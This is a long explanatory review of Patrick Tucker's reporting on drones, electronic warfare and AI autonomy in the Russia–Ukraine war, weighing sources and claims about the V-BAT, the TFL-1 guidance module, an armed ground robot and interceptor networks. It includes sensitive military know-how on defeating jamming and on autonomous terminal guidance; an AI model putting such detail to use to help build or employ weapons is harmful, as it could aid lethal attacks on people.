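# Patrick Tucker's reporting on drones, autonomy and AI in the Russia–Ukraine war

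## Who is Patrick Tucker, and how did his coverage of AI in this war begin?

Patrick Tucker is the science and technology editor of Defense One, a US trade publication on defence and national security. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, he has reported on the drones both armies use, the jamming that brings many of them down, and the artificial intelligence (AI) that armies and companies have brought to the war. In much of this reporting, he relays what Pentagon officials, Ukrainian officers, company executives and analysts told him or said in public, so how far to trust a given claim depends a good deal on who made it.

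Tucker wrote about the future before he covered defence. He was deputy editor of the magazine *The Futurist* for nine years, according to Defense One's *Author Archive*, and in 2014 he published *The Naked Future*, a book about prediction. Defense One launched in 2013 and belongs to GovExec, a publisher and events company that has released audience figures in its own publicity. *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney* (2021), a notice of new hires, put 77 per cent of Defense One's audience in the executive branch, Congress and the military. *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) gave a figure of well over a million page views a month.

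A lot of Tucker's material comes from events, some of which Defense One runs itself. GovExec announced in *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team* (October 2023) that he would lead a quarterly series called Genius Machines, on how AI might change military operations. Kevin Baron, then the executive editor, said in the anniversary notice that the live events' only purpose is journalism. In the same notice, GovExec offered companies a way to promote their brands to defence readers through the anniversary programme. Speakers' claims may still be true, but an official or chief executive on a conference stage has chosen what to disclose and often has a programme or product to defend.

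He also interviews people. His May 2026 story on an armed ground robot, which also ran as Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), draws on a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps and on the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska. Tucker often turns to analysts, especially Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology and advises CNA, a research organisation in Virginia. Bendett appears in two of Tucker's 2022 stories and discussed drones with him on Defense One Radio (2025). Tucker uses documents less. GovExec's *Author Archive* includes a story that uses a Pentagon briefing deck on the Golden Dome missile shield and another about a draft guest list for a speech by the defence secretary, but neither concerns Ukraine.

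### Drones, radio links and degrees of autonomy

The word "drone" covers machines that have little in common except that they carry no crew. In the first months of the war, both armies relied heavily on small commercial quadcopters, many made by the Chinese company DJI, to watch the enemy and sometimes drop grenades. Larger military drones such as the Turkish TB2 fly farther and carry better sensors.

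A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. OPB's *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes pilots wearing goggles that show the live picture as they steer explosive-laden drones straight into vehicles, trenches or people. One soldier can carry such a drone on their back. Its range is limited, however, because pilots generally fly it by line of sight within a small radius, according to CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine*, a report on a conference in Warsaw.

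One-way attack drones also destroy themselves when they strike, but the best-known ones are much bigger. Russia received its first Iranian-made Shaheds in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one near Kupiansk on 13 September, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The version CSIS describes was 11.5 feet (3.5 metres) long and had a 50-horsepower piston engine. Reporters often call these weapons "kamikaze" or "suicide" drones.

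Uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) carry supplies, wounded soldiers or weapons. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 of them to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Other uncrewed systems include boats and interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. Units increasingly combine these machines. For example, a ground robot may carry an FPV drone or an interceptor towards the front.

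Most drones need radio. An FPV pilot needs one link to steer the drone and another to see the video from it. Many drones also use satellite navigation, such as GPS, to work out where they are. Larger models can communicate with their operators beyond line of sight through communications satellites, though analysts at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, note that jammers on the ground or in the air can disrupt those links too.

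Electronic warfare (EW) is the use of radio energy to detect, disrupt or deceive an enemy's communications, navigation and sensors. Its crudest part is jamming, which Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute described in Business Insider's *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine* (2024) as blasting a satellite-navigation receiver with noise until it loses the signal. A single Russian system, the Zhitel, can reportedly shut down GPS, satellite communications and mobile-phone networks across a radius of tens of kilometres, according to Hudson Institute's *The Fall and Rise of Russian Electronic Warfare*. Deception replaces the expected signal with a false one. Some links are less exposed than others. A member of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian drone group, told The Record that Russian forces could locate terminals of the satellite-internet service Starlink but found it very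 hard to decipher their traffic.

Autonomy matters in this war partly because jammers cannot cut off a machine that needs no link to an operator. Degrees of autonomy differ in which tasks the software takes over. Under remote control, a person steers the machine and picks the target. At the next level, the machine follows a route that a person planned in advance. The Hudson analysts write that Ukrainian forces appear to have flown one or more TB2s along pre-planned routes to confuse the air defences of the Russian cruiser *Moskva* during the April 2022 attack on it. This kind of automation does not require AI in the current sense of the term.

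Machine vision, software that interprets the camera's picture, is a further step. Once a person picks a target, the drone can keep homing in on it even if the link drops. Engineers call steering over this last stretch terminal guidance. Such drones could not tell targets apart on their own and still relied on human intelligence, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 survey by the Institute for the Study of War. All these functions are forms of onboard autonomy, in which software on the machine does part of the job without a link to a person.

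A fully autonomous weapon would select and attack targets without a person choosing or approving each one. Whether anyone has used one in Ukraine is disputed. An interviewee told the journalist Paul Wells in 2026 that there were many claims of experiments but no full autonomy on the battlefield yet. In June of that year, Small Wars Journal asked in a headline whether fully autonomous drones had already killed Russian soldiers.

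### The story of April 2022

The AI in Tucker's early coverage of the war falls outside this scale because it was not aboard a weapon. On 21 April 2022, eight weeks into the invasion, Defense One published Tucker's *AI Is Already Learning from Russia's War in Ukraine, DOD Says* (2022). Tucker based the article on a single day, the Thursday, of a Genius Machines summit that Defense One hosted.

The main speaker was Maynard Holiday, the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering for modernization. Holiday said the Pentagon was using machine learning to sift large amounts of data from the war, produce battlefield intelligence and study how Russia fights. He said the public was not seeing the American intelligence capabilities being used to watch the battlefield, including the collection and archiving of intercepted signals. The department would analyse everything it had observed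 of Russian tactics and put the results into a database on which it could "train and then war game".

A war game is a simulated conflict that planners use to test forces and ideas. Holiday complained that most war games assume today's technology and behaviour. Holiday wanted to model change over time, including what the United States and its main rivals would have in 2025 or 2030, and was working on this with a mixed-reality laboratory at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific in San Diego. The aim was to show leaders the results and to compare different areas of technology.

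The worry about static war games looks well founded in hindsight, because a planner who assumed technology would stay as it was in April 2022 would have missed most of what followed. Ukraine's capacity to build drones rose from about 5,000 a year in 2022 to a projected 7 million in 2026, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*.

Gregory Allen, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said the tools for finding and following objects in drone video had improved considerably since 2017, when the public learned of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for object recognition. Object-recognition software learns from labelled examples what, say, a truck looks like from above, then marks likely trucks in new footage so that an analyst need not watch all of it. Allen said the military had also begun to apply the same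 methods to satellite photographs. The United States was not flying drones in Ukraine, as Tucker noted, but commercial satellite companies had made public large volumes of imagery that the software could analyse.

From this Tucker drew the story's boldest conclusion, that AI tools applied to publicly available imagery were producing critical information that helped Ukraine thwart Russian attacks. Nobody he quoted went quite that far. Allen said the technology had been useful for tracking events in Ukraine, and that the Pentagon and its allies were taking advantage of it. A few paragraphs earlier, Tucker wrote that how much intelligence Washington passed to Kyiv was a matter of conjecture. His claim may well be right, but Tucker names no attack that such analysis helped to stop. The headline also calls for caution, because it describes AI as "already learning" from the war, while Holiday,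 in the remarks Tucker quoted, spoke of the after-action analysis in the future tense.

Tucker cited Bendett last, on Russia. Tucker wrote that Russia's poor performance in the field and Western sanctions would probably slow its AI development without stopping it. Bendett made the narrower claim that even a battered economy would not keep the Russian defence ministry from thinking through what these concepts might mean after the war, which it could do without fielding anything. In August, *The Ukraine war and its impact on Russian development of autonomous weapons* (Bendett, 2022) explained that the interest ran deep because Russian military institutions had argued before the invasion that uncrewed systems would protect soldiers' lives and make missions more effective. Later events favour Tucker's stronger claim, as the Institute for the Study of War dates Russia's first use of drones with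 machine vision to mid or late 2023, well over a year into the sanctions.

All the AI software in the April story helped people understand a battlefield or rehearse for a future one, and none of it steered weapons or chose targets. There was a separate debate that spring about AI in weapons. In March, WIRED had reported on the KUB-BLA, a small Russian drone that dives into its target and explodes. Its maker, ZALA Aero, claimed that it could identify targets with AI. CSIS, Allen's think tank, responded in late May with *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, which added that this could change. Readers who confused the two subjects would have thought the war far more automated than it was.

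### Hobbyists, grenades and jammers

Tucker's next known story on drones in the war did not cover AI. In *Russia Is Training Drone Hobbyists to Fight in Ukraine*, published on 17 August 2022, Tucker described a three-month-old centre in occupied Donetsk that trained soldiers and civilians to fly drones in combat. The civilians did not formally join the military. Most of the detail came from an interview that an unnamed founder of the centre gave to the Russian news site Argumenty i Fakty.

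The founder said a combat operator must learn to work within a unit and alongside other forces, which a hobby pilot never has to do. Tucker could not see how "coordinated work in combat crews" differed from combat, and Bendett told him the scheme blurred the line between civilians and soldiers. Bendett thought the ministry would have to absorb it or somebody would have to shut it down, because it endangered civilians, even if they had volunteered.

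The founder also said that Ukrainian crews would drop a grenade from a drone on one flight and nothing on the next, so that Russian soldiers dreaded every buzz overhead. The founder of a drone school has an interest in making drones sound formidable, but this one added that the Russian side was not far behind. CNA's *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine Four Months In* (2022) also supports the basic picture of skies full of small drones. It found that Ukraine was probably operating a large number of small military and commercial drones, even if Russian official claims about them were inflated. The paper is not wholly independent of Tucker's own expert, Bendett, who advises CNA.

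In the first summer of the war, Tucker was already reporting the weakness in drones' radio links that would later push makers towards autonomy, though he treated it then as a problem of training and manpower. He wrote that an enemy could jam a drone's signals or hijack them to find the operator, who then became an easy target. Bendett said both sides were starting to lose operators this way, which made a steady supply of trained replacements more important. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, also described both armies using tracking software such as AeroScope to find and attack drone operators. It judged electronic warfare the most effective way of stopping drones.

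By October, the publication was also covering equipment. Defense One's *What Surprised One Drone Maker About Russia's War on Ukraine* (2022) covered Swarmly, a Cypriot company that had sent about 50 unarmed, jam-resistant drones to Ukraine and was upgrading them based on feedback from Ukrainian troops. The company had designed the drones for use against extremist groups. Its officials said they were proving effective against the Russian military, a claim that served the company's interests, but also cautioned that drones could not replace the larger weapons Ukraine needed.

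### The later stories in outline

In 2023 and 2024 Tucker wrote about jamming and how engineers were trying to get round it. Defense One's archive lists his articles from autumn 2024 on using mobile phones against GPS jammers, a new AI-powered strike drone and the US Army's response to more autonomous Russian drones. The GovExec list shows that in 2025 he covered the Pentagon's attempt to copy Ukrainian drone warfare and Europe's plans for a "drone wall". He recorded the podcast with Bendett that September. His ground-robot story followed in May 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) summarised it on 21 May. In June and July 2026 he wrote about Ukraine's prospects in the war.

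## Why did jamming lead drone makers to put guidance on board?

The radio link that Tucker described as a weakness in August 2022 is easiest to jam near the target. An FPV drone takes its steering commands from a transmitter that may be 10 kilometres behind it, while the jammer is often right beside the target. In open air, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. If the two transmitters are equally strong, the signal from a jammer 200 metres from the drone is therefore 2,500 times as powerful as the pilot's signal from 10 kilometres away. The drone can no longer pick the commands out of the noise, and the pilot loses control of it in the last seconds of the attack.

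Russian units jam in two main ways, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment in a zone of roughly 200 to 300 metres. Larger installations with powerful generators disrupt links over much wider areas. Pilots also lose the link without jamming, because hills and buildings block the signal and a diving drone drops behind them just before it hits.

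*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the most useful count from inside a drone team. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025 and found that 43 per cent of its sorties hit the intended target. Enemy electronic warfare brought down 31 per cent, more than half of all the failures. About 3 per cent failed because nobody had warned the team that Ukraine's own jammers were about to come on, and at least another 3 per cent failed because of interference from other drones. No manufacturer was involved in the count, but it covers only one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

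### Better radio links

In late 2023, the remedies for jamming that Ukrainians described in public were mostly better radios. Tucker (2023) reported *With continued Western support in question, Ukraine is betting on innovation* that December from a Maryland convention of the Association of Old Crows, a professional society for electronic warfare. The story's main technical source was Iaroslav Kalinin, a captain in the Ukrainian army reserve and chief executive of the drone startup Infozahyst.

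Kalinin said that modifications to small FPV drones let them fly up to 30 kilometres farther from their pilots and made them more resistant to jamming. His group was experimenting with unusual frequency bands, which help as long as Russian jammers don't cover them. It was also testing a form of mesh control, in which radios relay one another's signals so that a command can reach the drone by a second route if the first fails. A larger "mother ship" could carry heavily armed FPV drones part of the way and launch them in the air. The trade publication Breaking Defense, which also quoted Kalinin, described pilots constantly adjusting their frequencies and relaying the control signal through a second drone.

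None of this required AI, and Tucker did not suggest that it did. He gave no test results for the claims made by Kalinin, who had a commercial interest in selling drones.

Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, estimated in the same story that Russia had 18,000 to 20,000 electronic warfare troops. The estimate came from one side in the war, while Ukraine was pressing a reluctant Congress for aid. A headcount is also weak evidence of how many jammers Russia had or how well they worked. Kremenetskyi said that Western forces had greatly overestimated Russian electronic warfare at the start of the war, but he thought Russia still devoted considerable manpower to it.

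Drones that use fixed frequencies are vulnerable to jamming, as the American company Skydio learned. It had designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces met little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. Russian jammers cut the X2's links and damaged Skydio's reputation with Ukrainian troops, the company told CSIS. Frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch channels together, makes jamming harder. It was still rare in FPV drones when Jajcay served, partly because units flew cheap analogue models, and as many as a dozen teams might compete for a few frequencies. A relay drone hovering between the pilot and the target can carry the signal over hills, but it is another aircraft that can be lost, and the pilot still depends on a radio link.

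### Fibre-optic cable

The surest way to avoid radio jamming is to control the drone without radio. A fibre-optic drone unreels a hair-thin glass fibre as it flies, which carries commands and video as light. Hills don't block the video, as they can with a radio link. Some crews land the drone beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass.

The spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), and most units can fly these drones only 15 to 25 kilometres. Samuel Bendett, the analyst Tucker often quotes, told CEPA, a think tank, that the extra load makes the drones larger and slower, and so easier to shoot down. They cannot easily circle or double back without tangling the cable. In mid-2025, according to Jajcay, a model with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio drone of similar range. Several pilots he spoke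 to resisted using the cabled drones.

Making the spools is also hard. The fibre in drones lacks the protective sheath of an internet cable, and one kink or an uneven winding can ruin a reel. Ukrainska Pravda found that Russia orders ready-wound spools from China, while most Ukrainian makers wind their own on homemade machines. One Ukrainian commander said his crew's vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

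Units still want fibre-optic drones. In January 2026 a Ukrainian military analyst told the same outlet that these models made up no more than 15 per cent of drones along the front. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reported that the armed forces received 374,000 of them through state contracts in 2025 and, by April 2026, more than 92 per cent of that number again, or about 344,000 in under four months. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that by September they accounted for 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one of Ukraine's forces, but its choice shows that guidance software was never the only answer to jamming and, for many units, was not the main one.

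### Finding the way without satellites

The cheapest FPV drones have no GPS receiver and rely on a pilot and a navigator who know the terrain, so losing satellite navigation hardly affects them. It is a much bigger problem for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres into Russia, because they must first cross a strip of electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

Some of these drones carry satellite images and terrain data in an onboard computer. Software compares the stored pictures with the camera's view to locate the drone, a decades-old idea, and then steers it along a planned route that may have more than 1,000 waypoints. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) described a similar system that takes over on medium-range strike drones when the link to the operator drops.

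Map-matching guides a drone to a location, so it can work against a refinery but not against a truck that has driven away. It also needs a view of recognisable ground. Even against fixed targets, it may not be enough for the final approach. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone reportedly behind up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, flew parts of its route autonomously, but operators steered most of its final approach manually, according to CSIS.

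### The V-BAT

Tucker's best-known story about getting past jammers is *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW*, published in Defense One on 31 October 2024. It is about the V-BAT, a drone used for reconnaissance rather than strikes. Made by the San Diego company Shield AI, the V-BAT takes off vertically and can stay up for eight hours or more.

Nearly everything in the story came from Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president and co-founder. Tseng said Ukrainian special operators near Dnipro turned to the V-BAT in August, after Russian jamming disabled their other reconnaissance drones. They launched it about 40 kilometres behind the front, flew it 100 kilometres past the front, found Russian Buk air-defence missiles and called in HIMARS rockets, which destroyed them. Tseng watched the operation in person.

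Other accounts agree, but they also rely on Shield AI. Rozouvan (2025), in *Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024* for the defence publisher Janes, cited a company representative. CSIS, which had several discussions with the firm, reported that the flight went 95 kilometres into contested territory. Tucker noted that Tseng had told Congress about the mission, but that is still Tseng's own account. The only separate source Tucker mentioned was a Ukrainian operator who had backed up Tseng in the Wall Street Journal.

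Tucker also had a June 2024 report from the Ukrainian military, which Defense One had obtained. He described it in one sentence, saying the V-BAT had proved able to work under heavy jamming in ways that other drones could not. This is stronger evidence than Tseng's remark that the test flights were "wildly successful", because the Ukrainian military was not selling the aircraft. But Tucker did not say how many flights the report covered, how strong the jammers were or which other drones it used for comparison. Tseng supplied the detail that the V-BAT flew within 1,000 metres of the jammers. The June report also cannot confirm a mission in August. Tseng said that sceptics in NATO and the United States were unmoved by the June results and insisted on a trial against the enemy.

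CSIS found that in the early summer of 2024, the V-BATs in Ukraine coped with jamming through frequency hopping, changes of band and more powerful links, not through full autonomy. The June report is therefore probably evidence for good radios rather than for AI. Later that year the V-BAT's maker held a two-part demonstration, first against seven jammers at a test range and then on the Buk mission. For both, the aircraft carried software called Hivemind, which combines cameras, motion sensors and any available GPS signal to estimate the aircraft's position.

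Tucker wrote that Ukraine already had drones that used onboard computing to get through jamming, but that these suited one-way attacks with a small warhead. He explained that a reconnaissance drone still needs a communications link, however well it can fly alone, because it has to send coordinates back to the artillery.

### Following a target the pilot has chosen

A drone that only has to hit something has no such need once the pilot has found the target, so terminal guidance suits cheap FPV drones.

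Tucker singled out the TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. It consists of a camera and a small computer, costs around $50 to $100 and fits where an FPV drone's front camera normally goes. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, arranged a demonstration for CSIS. The pilot finds a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline as the view changes. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* compared this kind of targeting to a camera's autofocus.

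The TFL-1 steers the drone for the final 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which relayed a report in Le Monde. A portable jammer covers only 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's range and the drone can cross it without instructions. If the link still works, the pilot can intervene. In a test that WhoWhatWhy attended, an operator locked onto an old Lada, let the drone dive at it and took back control just before impact to save the car for the next run.

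The pilot still has to get the drone within sight of the target, and wide-area jamming can stop it long before that. A rival system, the VGI-9, partly deals with this by holding the drone's height, speed and direction across a jammed zone, so that the pilot may regain the link on the far side. Cameras also work poorly in fog and darkness. Operators told CSIS to expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", which may disable a tank without striking its weakest point. Russia is working on the same problem. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian developers announced serial production in May 2025 of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that they say needs neither satellite navigation nor a link to home in on a target its operator has chosen.

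### Does the TFL-1 make a hit four times more likely?

In May 2026, in Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning*, Tucker wrote that the TFL-1's manufacturer says it makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target. He attributed the claim correctly, but the company has usually been more careful, giving four times as the upper limit. Azhnyuk told Litnarovych, a reporter for UNITED24 Media, in September 2025 that the system had made strikes two to four times as effective. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, reported that the makers of another drone with the module gave the same range in April 2026. Azhnyuk has also spoken of an increase of "up to" four times.

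A fourfold gain is also impossible for a pilot whose hit rate is already above 25 per cent, because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. The table shows what different gains would mean, with the average number of drones per hit in brackets.

| Starting hit rate | After a twofold gain | After a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (10 drones) | 20% (5) | 40% (2.5) |
| 25% (4 drones) | 50% (2) | 100% (1) |
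| 43% (2.3 drones) | 86% (1.2) | impossible |

The last row shows the rate for Jajcay's team. If terminal guidance had saved every sortie that enemy jamming brought down, the team's rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent, about 1.7 times as high. Guidance might also have corrected some pilots' mistakes, but it could not have fixed the warheads that failed to explode in about 10 per cent of sorties.

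Older figures also show that the gain from AI depends on a pilot's starting hit rate. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, an October 2024 Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, cites a Ukrainian official who put the hit rate of most FPV units at 30 to 50 per cent, and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. The official predicted about 80 per cent with AI, which would multiply the hit rate by eight for the worst beginners but only by 1.6 for the best units. These figures are now out of date. In September 2025 Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, but the article gives no rate in reporting his remark.

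A CSIS study came closest to a before-and-after figure for 2025, putting the rate at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. The study summed this up as a three- to fourfold improvement, which Breaking Defense (2025) put at the top of its coverage, but those rates work out to an improvement of anywhere from 3.5 to 8 times. The study also gave 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots, who would gain much less. The rates came from interviews with military organisations and with companies, some of which sell guidance systems. Several interviewees agreed on them, which is some reassurance, but people in a small industry also repeat one another's numbers.

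The public evidence for the TFL-1 is mostly testimony. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of the 58th brigade, said in Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy* that the module had helped his pilots, who had flown with it since March 2025, overcome jamming. In November, Pavlov and Hunder quoted a pilot with the call sign Mex in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025). He said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. Mex also served in the 58th brigade, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Pavlov and Hunder also reported that industry figures thought such software often still needed improvement and that its performance varied with battlefield conditions.

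None of these figures comes from a trial in which the same pilots flew with and without the module against similar targets. Such a trial would be difficult at the front, partly because the jamming that makes guidance useful also cuts off the video needed to confirm a hit. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian maker, had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its targeting software by October 2024. Its chief operating officer told Reuters that drones using the software had definitely destroyed three tanks and many logistics targets, but that crews could not always confirm strikes near heavy jamming.

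The module would be worth buying even if it fell well short of quadrupling the hit rate. Azhnyuk put the added cost at about 10 per cent of the drone's price. If that is right, any improvement in the hit rate of more than a tenth would pay for itself, and doubling the rate would cut the drone cost per hit by 45 per cent. DroneXL (2026) reported that when the manufacturer Vyriy began selling a drone with the TFL-1 in September 2025, the whole aircraft cost about $448, and that dozens of Ukrainian units now use the technology.

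Azhnyuk was bolder about how fast it would spread. In Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*, he predicted that most frontline drones would have systems like his within six to nine months, or by June 2026 at the latest. In July, the headline of Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) seemed to support his prediction. Two months later, though, 70 per cent of the National Guard's drones were flying on cables, and a drone on a cable has much less need for a module that takes over when the radio fails.

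## How much did the machines he described decide for themselves?

A drone with a TFL-1 steers itself for the last few hundred metres, but only towards a target a pilot has chosen. No machine in use in Tucker's main stories from Ukraine decided more for itself than that. The table lists the machines roughly in order of how much their software does. The last row is a forecast by a Ukrainian official.

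| System, with year of Tucker's story | What people do | What the software does | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopters and FPV drones (2022, 2023) | Fly the drone, choose the target and strike | Keeps the aircraft steady | Remote control |
| Droid TW 12.7 ground robot (2026) | Operate it from a distance, choose the target and fire | Can set its own course, according to its maker | Remote control |
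| V-BAT reconnaissance drone (2024) | Decide what to attack and call in rockets | Works out the aircraft's position when GPS fails | Onboard navigation |
| FPV drone with a TFL-1 (2026) | Fly to the area and choose the target | Follows the target and flies the final approach | Terminal guidance |
| Network of interceptor drones (forecast, 2026) | Approve each interception | Detects, identifies and pursues | Human approval of a target the software found |

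### The robot at the crossroads

In May 2026, Tucker wrote about the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, built by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. A spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps told him that one of them had defended a key intersection under constant attack for 45 days, stopping every attempted breakthrough with no Ukrainian deaths. The spokesperson called this Ukraine's first fully robotic defence of a position, which is easy to misread as meaning that the machine fought alone.

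"Robotic" meant that no infantry stood at the crossroads. The operator sat about 10 kilometres away, according to the story in Washington Technology. Drones overhead watched for Russian movement, and once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator fired the gun. The robot replaced soldiers in one of the most dangerous jobs of the war, but people still made the decisions. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS noted that people operated those machines remotely too.

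Tucker's other source was the analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, whom he credited with first reporting the operation. She provided broader context, including an estimate that ground robots now do 80 per cent of the supply and evacuation work on the front lines. Every public account of the fighting itself originates with the corps or the unit that ran the robot.

The corps announced the mission on 22 December 2025 and released aerial footage of the robot firing, along with a short clip from the robot's own camera that showed it shooting at an unknown target. The next day, Business Insider's *Ukrainian troops say a 'droid' with a .50-cal machine gun held off* (2025) warned that the outlet could not verify where or when the footage was filmed. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform, repeated the corps's account without adding independent evidence.

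The unit is a ground-robot company called NC13. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, gave a more detailed and less dramatic version in January 2026, in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*. He said the robot had served at several positions over the 45 days, going wherever a local command post asked for it. Every two days it left its post so that a crew sheltering about 4 kilometres from the line of contact could service and reload the gun and recharge the battery. Each visit took four hours until the unit bought spare batteries with its own money, which cut the time to two hours.

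Zinkevych, who goes by Makar, had also told DevDroid that the robot drove up to a contested crossroads each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. The two accounts are compatible, but together they describe 45 days of duty with regular breaks, mostly in daylight, rather than an unbroken defence of one intersection. Neither account explains what kept Russian soldiers away at night. The absence of casualties is also less surprising than it sounds, since there were no infantry at the position.

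Even the date of the mission is uncertain. Tucker placed it "last summer", while Business Insider's second article put it in December. NC13 was only formed in September 2025, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month* had covered the mission by 15 November. If the 45-day mission was over by then, it must have begun by 1 October, so it probably ran from September into the autumn.

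The Ukrainian officials told Tucker that there was never enough battery charge or ammunition. They also said that driving a robot over broken ground is much harder than flying a drone, and that a drone pilot cannot simply switch to it. Makar said newcomers from civilian life often need up to six weeks of training. By comparison, soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. Tucker did not list jamming among the obstacles, which is odd because the robot is controlled by radio.

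DevDroid says the robot can also use AI to set its own course, but Business Insider said it was still unclear how much the robot could navigate or fight by itself. Nobody in these accounts claims that it chose a target during the 45 days.

The officials told Tucker that a soldier must control everything that happens in war. Kryzhanivska said it would be very dangerous to let ground robots decide whom to kill, because children and elderly people still live in the areas where Ukrainian forces operate. Small Wars Journal's summary of the story attributed her words to "one official", which made an analyst's view look like government policy. Tucker wrote that Ukraine limits what its lethal robots can do. That may describe current practice, but CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy.

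### Ten people to approve interceptions

The forecast in the table came from Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. Tucker quoted him in the Defense One article that also carried the TFL-1 claim. Aloian said Ukraine was linking its sensors, interceptor drones and operators into one network, and that one day "like 10 guys" would be responsible for approving interceptions. They could work from Kyiv, Lviv or cities abroad, he said, and after they gave approval the interceptor would go straight to its target automatically.

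In such a system, software does most of the judging before anyone is asked to approve an attack. Sensors pick up an object, and the software classifies it as a Russian attack drone, a decoy, a bird or a Ukrainian aircraft. A person then sees the result and approves or rejects the attack. Rejecting it can protect something the software has misidentified, if the person has enough information to notice the mistake. The approval step does not help when the software misses a Russian drone, because nobody is asked about it.

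Approval also comes before the chase, so it offers no protection if the interceptor loses its target and locks on to another object nearby, unless somebody is still watching and can call off the interceptor. Tucker does not report what the ten people would see on their screens, or whether they could abort an interception.

The time available for each decision also matters. If 500 drones arrived evenly over five hours, ten people would each have to make a decision every six minutes, which leaves time to look at a picture and ask a question. But if half the drones came within one half-hour, each person would have just over a minute per decision and may start to approve whatever the software proposes. And if a single click could release interceptors against a whole wave, nobody would be approving each target, and the network would count as a fully autonomous weapon.

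The stakes are lower than with the ground robot because a Shahed has no crew. The worst error would be an attack on a crewed aircraft.

Ukraine was still well short of Aloian's network in mid-2026. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times in June that the military had begun deploying human-piloted interceptors the previous August, and that since November they had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones. An operator selects the target and authorises the attack, and the software completes it. Varenikova wrote that more autonomy could allow interceptors to launch automatically on a radar warning.

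### AI drones up to early 2025

Expectations had exceeded what the technology could do before. In February 2024, analysts told Breaking Defense that AI drones had so far fizzled in Ukraine. Thirteen months later, Kateryna Bondar's study for CSIS found plenty of useful software but concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Bondar defined autonomy as a system's ability to reach a goal with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable conditions. According to the study, the main reason was that AI was not good enough. Sensors failed in bad weather, and software struggled to follow fast or camouflaged targets.

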